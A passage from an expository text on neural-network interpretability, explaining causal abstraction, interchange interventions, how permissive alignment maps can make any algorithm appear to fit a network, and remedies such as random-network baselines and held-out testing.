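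The argument is strongest against a short description of everything a capable network does, and weaker against short descriptions of single behaviours. Lillicrap and Kording accept that compact models work where the task is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. Similarly, an explanation of how a language model names the city where the Eiffel Tower stands doesn't need to cover the model's knowledge of unrelated things. A large store of facts can also have a simple organisation. One sentence can explain how to look up a name in a telephone directory, even though nobody can summarise the directory's contents. If a network retrieves its facts in some similarly regular way, researchers could describe the retrieval without listing the facts. Lillicrap and Kording say that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet, that only a more intelligent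 AI may manage it, or that it may be impossible, in which case somebody should look for a proof.

### What labels contribute

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth argues that developers would not make AI easier to interpret by building it from logical rules or explicit probabilities instead of neural networks. His example is a well-known causal diagram in the style of Judea Pearl. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth argues that the diagram seems easy to understand mostly because of the words that label its parts. A program that uses the diagram would behave the same if random strings replaced "season" and "sprinkler".

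The same diagram and equations could also describe something else. The season might affect the temperature of a bedroom and how much its owner exercises, both of which affect how well they sleep, which in turn affects how much work they get done the next day. The mathematics is the same whether the variables describe pavements or sleep. To find out what a variable stands for, someone has to connect it to things outside the model, and Wentworth holds that interpretability researchers try to do this when they ask whether a unit detects trees. Labelling a variable "tree" does not show that it tracks trees. Wentworth sees an advantage in networks here, because their units come without names that could be mistaken for knowledge of what they represent.

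A reader replied that the title goes too far, because the number of parameters matters. If one model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and another needs 5,000, it is fair to call the first easier to interpret. The difference between a trillion parameters and a quadrillion hardly matters, because nobody could interpret either model. The reader thought a better title would be that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant, inscrutable messes too.

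With that correction, the argument shows that shortness and meaning are separate requirements. A person given the five-variable diagram without its labels can still simulate it in their head and predict what happens if they set one variable by hand, but they cannot tell that it is about rain. A person with full access to a large network lacks both a small set of variables and a reason to think that each one stands for something in particular. A causal description has to supply the variables and an alignment map, which connects them to the network by matching internal states to the variables' values. Whoever proposes the description must also test whether the variables' names are accurate.

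### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Even a researcher who found the right variables might be unable to name them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine two collections of concepts, those a machine uses and those people have. People already know some of the machine's concepts and could learn others with effort and a good teacher. There might also be what they call alien concepts, which matter to the machine's computation but which nobody could ever translate into human terms.

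Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that this remainder is unimportant. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. Understanding here can draw on unlimited time, concise explanations, external memory and other tools for thinking. The conjecture concerns what networks learn when they generalise, meaning that they pick up regularities that also hold for inputs they were not trained on. A network that has memorised its answers may have no interesting algorithm to explain.

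Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability depends on at least the weak form. Researchers aim to explain networks to people, and they could not do so if people were unable to understand most of the concepts that matter, however good the researchers' instruments were. If the weak form were convincingly disproved, they should consider working on something else. If the strong form is true, people could in time learn whatever explanatory knowledge machines acquire, including scientific discoveries that machines make first.

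They offer no argument that the principle is true, and they call on others to make it precise and then prove or refute it. They limit it to systems "within some explanatory complexity class", which they have not yet defined. They do give a model for a proof. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps some minds are universal in a similar way and can explain any other mind of their class. The comparison is suggestive, but the result about computers covers only simulation, and a proof of the principle would also have to cover explanation. A person with enough paper and time could carry out a forward pass of Llama 3.1 405B by hand and get the next token, but they would probably have no idea why it was that one.

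The weak form also depends on how people measure "most". One measure that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention is the share of the variation in a network's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. An explanation could score very well on this measure and still omit something the network does once in a million runs, which may be the behaviour an auditor most wants to know about.

The principle is compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's position because the two concern different obstacles. A researcher could fail to understand a network because its concepts are alien, or because it contains too many facts, even if any child could understand each one, such as that clowns hold balloons. People might be able to understand every feature in a network individually, yet nobody might be able to give another person a working account of the whole.

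## What must a causal description of a network satisfy?

A description can give the right output for every input and still be wrong about how a network produces that output. Researchers try to exclude such descriptions by requiring causal abstraction, which holds when interventions on the network and the corresponding interventions on the description have corresponding results. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) traces the idea to the philosophy of causation and to causal modelling, where people developed it independently of machine learning. Geiger and colleagues mention applications to weather patterns and human brains. They expect that full access to a network will allow stricter tests.

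### Two models and a map between them

Take a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Its two hidden units pass on their weighted sums unchanged:

- h1 = a + b + c
- h2 = a + b − c
- Y = h1

Suppose somebody proposes that this network first adds a and b, and then adds c to that partial sum. This proposal is also a causal model, with the equations S = a + b and Y = S + c. The network's own equations are the low-level model, L, and the proposed equations are the high-level model, H.

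An alignment map connects the two. It sorts the variables of L into groups that do not overlap, one for each variable of H, plus a leftover group that H ignores. For each group except the leftovers, a function converts the group's values into a value of the matching variable in H. Together, these functions turn a complete record of one run of L into a record of one run of H, a conversion that Geiger and colleagues write as τ. The map also turns interventions on L into interventions on H, which they write as ω. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

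τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

Here L_i is the network after the intervention, and Solve lists the values that all its variables then take. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then run the description. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that both routes must give the same setting of the high-level variables. Some interventions on L have no counterpart in H, and ω does not have to cover those.

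### Interchange interventions

Researchers usually test the condition with an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. They run the model on the base but set a variable to the value it takes on the source. On the network alone, this is activation patching, and Geiger and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. To test a description, researchers make the same intervention in the network and the description and compare the outputs.

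Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). In the description, S is 3 on the base and 9 on the source, so replacing 3 with 9 gives a predicted output of 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the hidden values (h1, h2) are (6, 0) on the base and (15, 3) on the source. The output is 15 if we swap in h1 alone, 6 if we swap in h2 alone, and 15 if we swap in both, so no choice of whole units gives 12.

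The prediction comes true if the map uses a combination of units. Half the sum of h1 and h2 is a + b, because the two c terms cancel, and half their difference is c. We can therefore describe the hidden layer by S = (h1 + h2)/2, which the map uses, and D = (h1 − h2)/2, which belongs to the leftover group. No information is lost, since h1 = S + D and h2 = S − D. The base has (S, D) = (3, 3) and the source has (9, 6). Replacing only the base's S with the source's gives (9, 3), which converts back to h = (12, 6), and the output is 12, as predicted. The prediction also comes true for any other pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention, because the variable is spread over several units.

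Reading weighted sums of units makes the search harder. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers can test each unit individually and, in theory, all 2ⁿ subsets of n units, using only the network itself. But there are infinitely many weighted sums, so finding the right one requires an additional component, such as a trained classifier.

The test can also reject a description. Suppose somebody claims that the network first computes T = b + c and then adds a. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both produce the hidden values (6, 0), but T is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. Any function of the hidden values must give the same result for both inputs, so no function can map this layer to T.

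However, a network can pass this test without computing S as an intermediate step. Here, h1 adds all three numbers in one step, so the network never adds a and b before adding c, even though it behaves under these swaps as if it had formed S. The output also does not depend on h2, so deleting that unit would not change any answer, but S could then no longer be recovered, because h1 alone does not separate a + b from c.

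### Right outputs from the wrong description

The network described earlier, which finds the larger of two positive numbers, shows why researchers need to test more than outputs. It adds three units, H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 + x2), and halves the total. Geiger and colleagues simplify it using three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They prove that these operations are enough to build any alignment. In this case they drop the third unit, merge H1 and H2, and reduce the merged values to yes or no, according to whether x1 is at least as large as x2. The resulting description outputs x1 for yes and x2 for no.

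This description is right for every input, and Geiger and colleagues present it as an abstraction of the network, but it fails an interchange intervention. Take (2, 6) as the base and (5, 2) as the source. The source's answer is yes, so the description predicts the base's x1, which is 2. But when we insert the source's values H1 = 3 and H2 = 0 into the network, the output is (3 + 0 + 8)/2 = 5.5. The prediction is wrong because the network uses the size of the difference between x1 and x2, while the description includes only its sign. We can correctly predict 5.5 with a description that has a variable for the difference itself, here 3, and the rule "add its absolute value to x1 + x2 and halve the result".

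### Scoring a description

The standard score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions for which the network and the description give the same output. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a network receives two pairs of shapes, where each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether those two answers agree. They hand-built a network with 24 hidden units, and aligned four units with the comparison of the first pair and four others with the comparison of the second.

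With the base (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". With the source (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), only the second pair matches. If we replace the result of the base's first comparison with the source's result, the algorithm treats neither pair as matching and answers "true". Copying the four aligned units from the source has the same effect on the network. There are 81 possible inputs, which make 6,561 combinations of one base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with a separate source for each comparison. Running the accompanying code confirmed that the network and the algorithm agree in every case, so the score is 100 per cent.

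A score below 100 per cent is harder to interpret because it depends on which inputs the researcher draws. Suppose a researcher wrongly aligns S with h1 in the three-number network. The description predicts the source's a + b plus the base's c, while the network outputs the source's total, so the two agree only when both inputs have the same c. The score is 10 per cent if c is a random digit from 0 to 9, but 100 per cent if every test input has c = 3. When the output is either true or false, a useless description can score about 50 per cent by luck. If the base and the source are always the same input, the score measures only whether the description correctly predicts the network's ordinary outputs.

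It also matters how the errors are summarised. In another example, Geiger and colleagues compare ordinary addition with a description that handles only multiples of ten. If it rounds 17 and 25 down before adding them, it gets 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. When the last digits are random, the description is right 55 per cent of the time and 10 too low otherwise. A researcher could report that success rate, the average error of 4.5 or the maximum error of 10. Geiger and colleagues leave this choice to the user, who also decides how to measure the distance between two results and how likely each intervention is to be tested.

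### The domain of a description

The domain of a description is the set of inputs and interventions over which someone claims it holds. The six-weight network, which outputs H1 + H2, needs a longer description as the domain grows. If x1 is always larger than x2, "it subtracts x2 from x1" is enough. To cover all inputs, the description has to be "it computes the absolute difference between x1 and x2". To cover the earlier run with H1 set to 1 by hand, the description also needs an intermediate variable for the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, which the map computes as H1 − H2. In that run, the variable and the output are both 1.

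Even this description fails on the earlier patch that forced the hidden values to (3, 4). The intermediate variable is −1, so the description predicts an output of 1, but the network outputs 7. Geiger and colleagues recommend a procedure for interchange interventions in which the map is undefined when a group of units is in a state that no input produces, so this run would not count against the description. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, suggest testing outside those states too. Excluding states that no input produces is reasonable for someone who wants to explain the network's ordinary behaviour, but someone who plans to edit its activations can't rely on a description tested this way, because edits may produce such states.

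A description of a language model may also need to be restricted to a narrow domain of inputs. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained on English accounts of actions in a small, closed setting. Its activations represented the state of that setting after each action, but nobody had shown that this representation explained anything when the input was about other subjects. They call such a description a local world model and speculate that it is the most anyone can hope to find for general-purpose systems.

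### Causal completeness

Li and colleagues also define when a description accounts for everything a network does. They cut the network at some layer, so that the first part computes an internal state z from the input and the second part computes the output from z. A function g converts z into a simpler state, m = g(z). The simpler state is causally complete if some function of m alone gives the network's output for every z. Anyone who knew how a change to z affected m could then predict its effect on the output.

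In the three-number network, S is not complete, because the output also depends on c. S and D together are complete. So is h1 alone, since the output is h1, but we can't learn anything about the intermediate steps from h1. A complete description therefore leaves out nothing that affects the output, but it may not break the computation into useful parts.

Li and colleagues call completeness a strong condition. Because the world is so complex, they think it unlikely that anyone will ever find a complete world model inside ChatGPT, but they consider it possible for networks trained on artificial tasks, such as addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. They offer no proof of this.

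They also propose a weaker condition, under which the simpler state has to determine only some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote positive text when the researchers held that unit at one and negative text when they held it at zero. The unit determines the tone of what follows, but not the next character.

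### How much the map may do

A complicated map could itself compute the variable that the network is supposed to have computed. Li and colleagues therefore require researchers to fix a class of simple functions in advance and choose the map from it. The class might allow only the values of single units, only weighted sums, or only networks with a limited number of units.

They also require that a "learned" world model satisfy another condition, that no equally simple function of the input gives the same variable. S fails this condition because a + b is already a weighted sum of the inputs. Finding S in the hidden layer shows that the layer has kept some information, but is not evidence that the network has computed anything new. Similarly, a variable is "emergent" in their sense only if no equally simple function of the output gives it. If developers train a network to report the tone of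 a text, they should expect to find the tone in the layer before the output.

Geiger and colleagues worry more about excluding too much. Many researchers assume that networks represent features as directions, in which case weighted sums would be enough to read them. Geiger and colleagues leave this assumption out of their theory because a network might store a variable in a curved arrangement that no weighted sum can read. They allow any reversible change of coordinates and leave it to experiments to show which ones are useful. A researcher can accept both points by starting with weighted sums, trying more flexible maps only if weighted sums fail, and reporting which kind the result required.

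### What each kind of evidence supports

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level does not settle a question at a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability researchers should say which level their evidence reaches. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

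| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations occur together with refusals? | Researchers can predict refusals from this layer | Whether this layer computes the refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them has this effect on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
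| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

Probing is a common source of evidence for the lowest rung. A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. Somebody with the right equipment might manage this, but it would not show that the pond represents the word. Joshi and colleagues cite a similar case in the language model BERT. A probe could identify parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97 per cent accuracy, but when other researchers removed the information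 that such probes rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

Millière and Buckner hold that activations represent something only if they carry information about it, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent it. Probing provides evidence only about whether they carry information. An interchange intervention also provides evidence about their influence, because researchers change the activations and then check the output. It can even create a misrepresentation. In the three-number example, the hidden layer after the swap represents a partial sum of 9, although a and b add up to 3, and the output is based on 9.

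Ablation, patching and steering (adding a direction to the activations to push behaviour one way) provide evidence on the rung of intervention. If adding a direction makes a model refuse more often, researchers have found a way to control refusals. Joshi and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish that the direction is a variable in the model's own computation of whether to refuse. The direction might mix several concepts, or it might work through a mechanism that ordinary prompts never activate. They recommend supporting the stronger claim by checking that the direction works on other kinds of text and, ideally, passes a test of causal abstraction.

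Full access makes some counterfactual questions easy. A researcher can rerun a network on the same input with one value changed, whereas a doctor cannot redo the same patient's treatment. Joshi and colleagues still consider most counterfactual claims about language models very hard to verify, partly because the researcher has to specify what stays fixed, such as whether a changed value applies everywhere or only on one connection. Questions about concepts are harder still. To find out whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, a researcher needs a map from activations to "recognised as harmful", and the answer can be no more reliable than that map.

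Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. The wording of about half the claims could be read as asserting more than the evidence supported. For example, some papers claimed, based on patching results, to have found "the" circuit for a behaviour, although patching does not rule out other circuits. The study judged claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

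### A checklist for causal descriptions

These conditions, together with the earlier points about length and human understanding, give seven things to check in any proposed description. The right-hand column applies them to the description "S = a + b, then Y = S + c".

| Requirement | What to check | Three-number network |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does it match what the network computes inside, including under interventions? | Yes, for swaps of S |
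| Completeness | Do its variables determine the whole output? | Yes, with S and c together |
| Stated domain | For which inputs and interventions does somebody claim that it holds? | Any three numbers, and changes to the inputs or S |
| Tolerated error | How large and how frequent may mismatches be, and is the figure an average or a worst case? | No error |
| Brevity | Is it much shorter than the network's own arithmetic? | Barely |
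| Limits on the map | Which functions may connect activations to variables? | Weighted sums of h1 and h2 |
| Use to a person | What can somebody do with it that they could not do with the weights alone? | Very little, because the network is already simple |

Brevity conflicts with several of the other requirements. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that a capable network contains a huge number of arbitrary facts, a complete description must be long. A wider domain also tends to require more variables, as it did for the six-weight network. Researchers can keep a description short by tolerating more error, but then it may omit rare behaviour. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety might require a perfectly faithful account for some inputs and a looser one for the rest.

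Strict limits on the map can conflict with faithfulness and completeness, because the permitted functions may be unable to read a variable that the network uses. Looser limits make a match easier to find but also make it weaker evidence. Stating the domain and the tolerated error does not make any other requirement harder to meet.

A causal description can also be useful without being faithful to the network. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Neel Nanda and others to judge interpretability work by its success on practical test tasks, chosen so that success would bring a larger goal closer. They reply that success on a test task is a good guide to other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere. They cite probes that stopped working well when the data changed. The precision needed depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that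 someone steering a model may only have to locate a group of related concepts, while someone editing a single fact has to isolate the individual variable that carries it.

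## Does a causal description exist for every network?

Every network has at least two causal descriptions that require no search. One is the network's own arithmetic. If the alignment map pairs each activation with itself, every intervention on the network matches the same intervention on the description. The other is a lookup table that lists the output for each possible input. The table has no intermediate variables, so it meets the condition for causal abstraction when researchers change only the input. The table has 16 rows for a network that takes four bits, but it would need 10⁵⁰ rows to cover just the ten-token prompts of a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

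The first description is as long as the network, and the second is usually far longer and leaves out everything between input and output. But a description with a few intermediate variables also nearly always exists if the alignment map can be any function.

### A map that computes XOR

The exclusive or of two bits, written a XOR b, is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a layer with two units just copies its inputs, so that h1 = a and h2 = b, and the next step outputs Y = h1 XOR h2. Somebody claims that the copying layer has already computed the XOR. They describe the network as computing S = a XOR b and then outputting Y = S. To find S in the layer, they map (h1, h2) to (S, R), where S = h1 XOR h2 and R = h2. The map loses no information, since h1 = S XOR R and h2 = R.

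| Hidden state (h1, h2) | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (1, 0), the base has (S, R) = (0, 1) and the source has S = 1. Replacing the base's S with the source's gives (S, R) = (1, 1), which converts back to the hidden state (0, 1), and the network outputs 1, as the description predicts. The other 15 combinations of base and source also pass, because after any swap the network computes (S XOR R) XOR R, which equals S, the output the description predicts.

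But the layer only copied its inputs. The network computes XOR one step later, and the description passes because the map computes it early. A researcher who trusted the description might search the earlier weights for ones that compare the two bits, but none of them do.

A cruder alignment, in which S corresponds to both units together, also passes. Swapping S then replaces the whole layer, so the network gives the source's answer regardless of what the layer computes.

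### Any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. If a network performs a task correctly, and the alignment map may be any reversible function, then every algorithm for that task passes every interchange intervention on that network. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
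2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the map gives each hidden state a serial number and describes the layer by new coordinates that each contain the whole number, so the state for input 17 becomes (17, 17). The first coordinate stands for the variable S, which can be calculated by looking up the input with that number. Replacing the first coordinate with the one from input 42 gives (42, 17), which no input produces, so the map's designer can convert it back into any activations. The designer calculates what the algorithm would output with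 the S of input 42 and the rest of input 17, and chooses activations that make the network output the same thing. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

A map like this is a lookup table of the test answers. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting and point out that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples.

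The theorem's second assumption excludes some networks, including the three-number network described earlier, which can give different inputs the same hidden values. When a layer discards information, a wrong description can fail because it depends on the missing information. Language models probably discard less. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different hidden values in every layer, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Real computers round their numbers, so the proof applies to them only approximately. In a small trained network, the team checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same hidden state.

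### Algorithms in untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps in practice, using gradient descent to make interchange interventions succeed. They used two main kinds of map. A linear map rotates the activations, and the intervention then swaps some of the new coordinates. A non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which can have several layers.

In one task, the model reads a very short story and has to complete it with a name. For example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named at the start. It then outputs the other name. The team tested this algorithm on four Pythia models, which are open language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learn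 the task. With a non-linear map, however, the algorithm scored 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on all four models before training, when their weights were still random. The score counts only runs with an intervention, so the algorithm can score 100 per cent on a model that gets ordinary runs wrong.

The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, even at the start. Even an untrained model's activations depend on every word of the text, so a powerful map can presumably compute from them who gave the mango away, and then insert activations that make the model produce the right name. Each map learned from a million interventions, which is enough data to learn the task itself.

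In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer in advance. Let A, B and C each be true when a certain pair of inputs matches. Then "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" are equivalent, but they have different intermediate steps. The team trained some networks to hold the first formula's steps in their second layer and others to hold the second's, then tested both kinds of network for both sets of steps. The approximate scores for that layer were as follows.

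| Steps imposed in training | Steps tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | The same | 100% | 100% |
| "A and B", "B and C" | B, "A or C" | 75% | Almost 100% |
| B, "A or C" | The same | 100% | 100% |
| B, "A or C" | "A and B", "B and C" | 65% | 100% |

With the non-linear map, the wrong steps scored almost as well as the right ones. Someone who didn't know how the team had trained the networks could not have told from these scores which steps a network used.

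Some attempts failed. In a task much like the earlier one with two pairs of shapes, non-linear maps gave one algorithm more than 80 per cent even on untrained networks. But a second algorithm, which copies the first input into a variable and does everything else in one step, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, even on trained networks. When the team cut the map's training data from 1.28 million interventions to 1,000, the map fitted those 1,000 with over 99 per cent accuracy. They conclude that the map the theorem requires is probably too complicated for a reversible network of that size to learn.

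### Newman, Putnam and Chalmers

Philosophers discussed the same problem long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that science gives us knowledge only of the structure of the unobserved world, meaning how its parts are related. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that any collection with the right number of things can have any structure. For example, the claim that some relation puts three unseen objects in order is true of any three objects. We can list them in any order and let "comes before" mean "is earlier on the list", so we learn from the claim only that there are three objects.

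*Is structure not enough?* (2003) defends Russell by arguing that Newman failed to show that structural claims are uninformative. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes two readings of Russell. If he meant only that some relations or other have a certain structure, his claims concern only how many objects there are. If he meant the structure of the relations that actually hold between the objects, his claims are far from trivial. Claims about networks can be read in the same two ways. "There is a map under which this layer contains S" is true of almost any layer, but "S is half the sum of h1 and h2" could easily be false.

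In 1988 Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, such as a simple traffic light. Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical object implements every such automaton. A rock lying in the sun, for instance, passes through a series of slightly different physical states, p1, p2, p3 and p4. If we call p1 and p3 "red" and p2 and p4 "green", the rock's states follow the same sequence as a light that alternates between red and green.

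Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementation requires much more than matching one sequence of states, as the rock does. The object must also be one that would have behaved correctly in other circumstances, as a traffic light would have if it had started on green or if a pedestrian had pressed the button. Chalmers also recommended using automata whose states have several parts, each matched to its own part of the object. Very few objects satisfy these conditions for any particular automaton. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period any object of the kind Putnam described matches the series of states an automaton goes through in one run of a program.

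Researchers can test a neural network in the way Chalmers wanted, because they can rerun it and change its state. Even so, interchange interventions don't rule out trivial descriptions, because whoever picks the map decides both what the network's states are called and which changes to the network count as "changing S".

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the theory against Putnam, a similar argument by John Searle, and Sutter and colleagues. It concedes that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if there are no limits on the maps used to translate between them. On this view, the triviality comes from allowing unlimited maps. The paper notes, for instance, that even reversible networks with several layers could not learn the interventions involved. This is a good answer for the algorithm that stayed near 50 per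 cent, but it is less convincing for the untrained language models, where maps of that kind did learn the interventions. Asking whether a causal description exists is therefore informative only after specifying which maps are acceptable, and the answer can then be no.

### Which maps to allow

In practice, most researchers allow only linear maps because they assume that networks represent features as directions. The results above give this some support. Linear maps favoured the right steps in both kinds of specially trained network, and in the mango task their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to accept the assumption for this reason, but say they cannot justify the inference formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of it.

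The assumption also seems false for some variables. Researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map can find the plane that contains the circle, but no weighted sum gives the position around it.

Even when the assumption is true, a linear test can accept the wrong description. It can accept the false claim about the copying layer, even though no weighted sum of a and b equals a XOR b. Suppose the next step is the six-weight network, which outputs the absolute difference of its inputs and therefore computes XOR on bits. We need only a linear map to replace the base's difference h1 − h2 with the source's and keep the base's sum h1 + h2. With the base (1, 1) and the source (1, 0), the difference changes from 0 to 1 and the sum stays at 2. The hidden state becomes (1.5, 0.5), and the output is 1, as the false claim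 predicts. The prediction also holds for every other pair of base and source inputs.

In this example, S is the absolute value of a weighted sum of activations. A researcher can reject the claim only by requiring S itself to be a weighted sum. Sutter and colleagues observe that the usual method of searching for maps mostly ignores the last step, which converts the swapped coordinates into values of the variable.

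Researchers could also limit the map's complexity, for example by capping its number of layers or units, or give more credit to descriptions that need simpler maps. As the largest Pythia model learned the mango task, simpler maps became good enough, until maps with one or two layers gave a perfect score. Researchers who set such a limit assume that networks store their variables in forms that are simple by their chosen measure. No one has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it.

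In the XOR example, a budget that allows even one XOR is too large. It makes sense to set the budget according to the claim, so that the map is too weak to perform the computation that the description attributes to the network. The condition that Li and colleagues place on "learned" world models has this effect, since it excludes any variable that an equally simple function could compute from the input. The copying layer fails this condition because it is identical to the input.

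### Testing on new cases

Researchers can also learn a map from some interventions and test it on others. Sutter and colleagues did this throughout, and the untrained models scored 100 per cent on new sentences, though these contained the same names as the training sentences. When the team tested the largest Pythia model with new names, they could no longer align the untrained version with the algorithm, but the trained version still scored 100 per cent with a non-linear map and reasonably well with a linear one.

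This test separated trained from untrained models even with a powerful map. It assumes that the network represents a variable the same way for new inputs as for old ones, so one map should work for both. It also depends on choosing the new cases well, since new names made a difference here but new sentences did not.

Testing on new cases guards against maps that have memorised answers, but a wrong description can still pass if the map has learned a general rule for doing the network's task, because the map will then generalise as well as the network does. The XOR map, for example, is correct for every possible input, so it cannot fail on a new case.

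### Comparing with random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for those that would look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that researchers should routinely check whether their methods also produce explanations for networks that have learned nothing.

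The paper sets the weights of the language model BERT at random, runs 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looks for patterns in the activations that correlate with whether a review is positive. Some patterns pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, as about 5 in every 100 would by chance. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove these. But a probe trained on the random activations also predicts the tone of the reviews with some success, probably because the activations still reflect which words a review contains.

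Earlier studies collected in the paper found the same weakness in many methods. Maps of which parts of an image influenced an answer can look plausible even after the network's weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, find features that seem meaningful in random transformers. Searches for circuits have also produced explanations of random networks. Most of these results are harder to dismiss than the BERT correlations, because the effects can be much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network.

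As a remedy, the paper proposes a statistical test in which a researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on, say, 20 copies with random weights. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the trained network were no different from the copies. It is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent, if the trained network scores higher than all 20 copies, and 2/21, or nearly 10 per cent, if one copy scores at least as high. When the paper applies such a test to probes, some apparent discoveries disappear and the measured effects become much smaller.

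Researchers can also randomise less than the whole network. They can reset one block of layers, rotate a layer's activations at random, shuffle the labels, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Several of these take no more compute than one forward pass. The baselines test different things. Comparing with a partly trained checkpoint, for example, shows whether a result depends on the later stages of training.

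Using a random network as a baseline assumes that it lacks the mechanism being tested but is otherwise a fair comparison. This baseline would have exposed the problem with the mango task, because the largest Pythia model scored about 100 per cent with a non-linear map both before and after training. The score is therefore no evidence that the trained model uses the algorithm, though it may. The comparison also isn't always fair. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training may have squeezed these models' activations into fewer directions, which would make the relevant information harder to extract with the map.

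*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls passing such tests a low bar. Two incompatible descriptions will both pass if each scores far higher on a trained network than on random ones.

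## Is there only one correct causal description?

Two incompatible descriptions can fit the same evidence. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it is compatible with everything an experiment could show. Suppose a signal passes through two amplifiers in a sealed box and comes out six times as strong. The first amplifier might double it and the second triple it, or the other way round, and no measurement at the two ends of the box can show which. To get a single answer, an engineer could assume that the amplifiers are identical, so that each multiplies the signal by about 2.45, or she could open the box and feed a signal into the second amplifier alone.

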